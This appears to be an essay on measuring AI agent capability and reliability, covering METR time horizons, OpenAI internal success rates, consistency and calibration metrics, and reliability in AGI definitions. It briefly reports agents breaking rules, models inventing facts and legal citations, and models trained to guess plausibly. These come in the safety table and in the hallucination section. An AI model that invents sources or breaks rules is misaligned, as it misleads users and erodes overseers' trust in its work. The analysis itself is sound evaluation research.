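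METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on tasks that a computer can mark. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

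### Success rates inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. OpenAI has published figures for the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), in November the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

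The success rate was 79% for monitoring model training but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if staff give harder work to better models, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam estimates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

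Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. The professionals it times are new to the project, like new hires, and Naam says an expert could be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, gaps of about threefold and fourfold would remain. The projections could explain some of the rest, because they are extrapolations from a general index of AI capabilities and METR hasn't measured horizons for those models. Even so, an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a company can give a model any three-hour task and expect it to succeed four times out of five.

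In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar shortfall when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The components of agent reliability

A harmless formatting mistake and a deleted database lower an AI agent's success rate equally. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four components with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models five times on each task from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

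| Component | What the measures cover | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same | Results often differ between runs |
| Robustness | Performance after tool failures, changes of data format and paraphrased instructions | Most models cope with failures and formats, but many are sensitive to paraphrases |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better overall, but models still often can't single out their failures |
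| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Newer models break far fewer rules, and serious harm is rare |

For consistency of results, they use

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. It also contributes 1 if all five fail, since the measure rewards a predictable result, whether good or bad.

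Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra.

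This slow progress is partly a result of how the score works. If a model's chance of success on every task improves from 50% to 80%, its consistency rises from 0 to only 0.36, while its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises more than tenfold, from 3% to 33%. Two thirds of the consistency component also depends on how much the agent's steps and costs vary between runs, but an accountant who checks invoices in a different order each month isn't unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that similar steps may be undesirable in creative work.

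Their data still show that agents often fail at tasks they have completed before. Where a model's settings allowed it, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies its answers, but the results still differed between runs.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't need a separate measure of reliability. This is true near the top of the scale. A system that fails 0.1% of attempts on average will fail at least once in five attempts on at most 0.5% of tasks, however its errors cluster. At 80% accuracy, that share can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so a separate measure is still necessary.

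### Invented facts and misplaced confidence

An unreliable system is much easier to use if it can indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Most exams don't test this, and many discourage candidates from admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a candidate who is only 20% sure should guess. If a correct answer earns one mark and a wrong one loses four, she should answer only when she is more than 80% sure. A model trained and tested under the first rule will learn to produce a plausible answer when it doesn't have the correct one.

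The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues allots four points for avoiding made-up facts, and GPT-5 earned none of them. A legal test in OpenAI's recent results is much stricter, since one invented citation reduces the whole document's score to zero. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed this test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. But a document can also fail for missing a requirement, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model invents a source.

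The evidence is better on whether agents can judge their own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after completing a task. They measured calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and vice versa. Suppose it completes eight of ten tasks. If it reports 80% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which two to check. If it reports 60% for the eight successes and 50% for the two failures, it is poorly calibrated, but the user can find both failures by checking the tasks with the lowest confidence first.

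Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. Faulty tests can hide good calibration, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and calibration scores rose when Rabanser and colleagues used only the sound tasks.

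For most users, discrimination is the more valuable of the two. Suppose a system gets 80% of its tasks right and a person has time to check and correct a fifth of them. If the system is always less confident on the tasks it fails, the person can check those and end up with all the work correct. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, using it to choose what to check is no better than choosing at random, and the share of correct work rises only to 84%.

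### Whether AGI requires human-level reliability

Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to a person's, while Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. The two positions are compatible because people aren't perfectly reliable either. The real disagreement is about a system that handles as many subjects as a person but makes more mistakes.

The reply that people also make mistakes is right about generality, because unreliability alone doesn't reduce the number of things someone can do. A doctor at the end of a night shift makes more mistakes than usual, but she still knows medicine and can drive, cook and argue about politics.

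However, the reply doesn't establish that models err about as often as people, and the best-known measurements can't settle this. METR calculates human times only from successful attempts, so its horizons don't show how often the professionals failed. Rabanser and colleagues tested no people. Including human-level reliability in a definition would first require having people do the same long tasks several times and counting their failures.

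Reliability depends on whether workers make the same errors, as well as how many they make. If two people each independently miss 5% of the mistakes in a set of accounts, only 0.25% get past both of them. Two copies of one model could both miss the same 5%. Organisations rely on colleagues to catch one another's mistakes, so replacing all the staff with copies of one model could make an organisation less reliable even if the model errs no more often than each person did.

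A definition of AGI needs some standard of reliability, because it has to specify what "can do a task" means. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in a thousand attempts, but nobody would say that a student who gets 1% of her chemistry questions right can do chemistry. Any definition that sets a pass mark and a number of attempts is setting a standard of reliability, even if the word never appears in it.

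How reliable a system must be for a job depends on how much harm a failure would do and who is there to catch it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate no pilot could demonstrate in a lifetime of flying. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that systems which act on the world or retain memory should also pass tests of recoverability and governability, meaning roughly whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can keep control of them.

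Requirements like these belong in a standard for deployment. If they were part of the definition, whether a system counted as AGI could depend on whether its owner had hired someone to check its work. The definition could more simply require that the system succeed about as often as the reference group on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, and that some of those tasks be long.

This division doesn't work for every definition. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Gubrud's definition requires systems that could replace people in industry and war. A system that makes too many mistakes to do a job unsupervised can't replace the person doing it, so under these definitions a system must be reliable enough to deploy before it counts as AGI.
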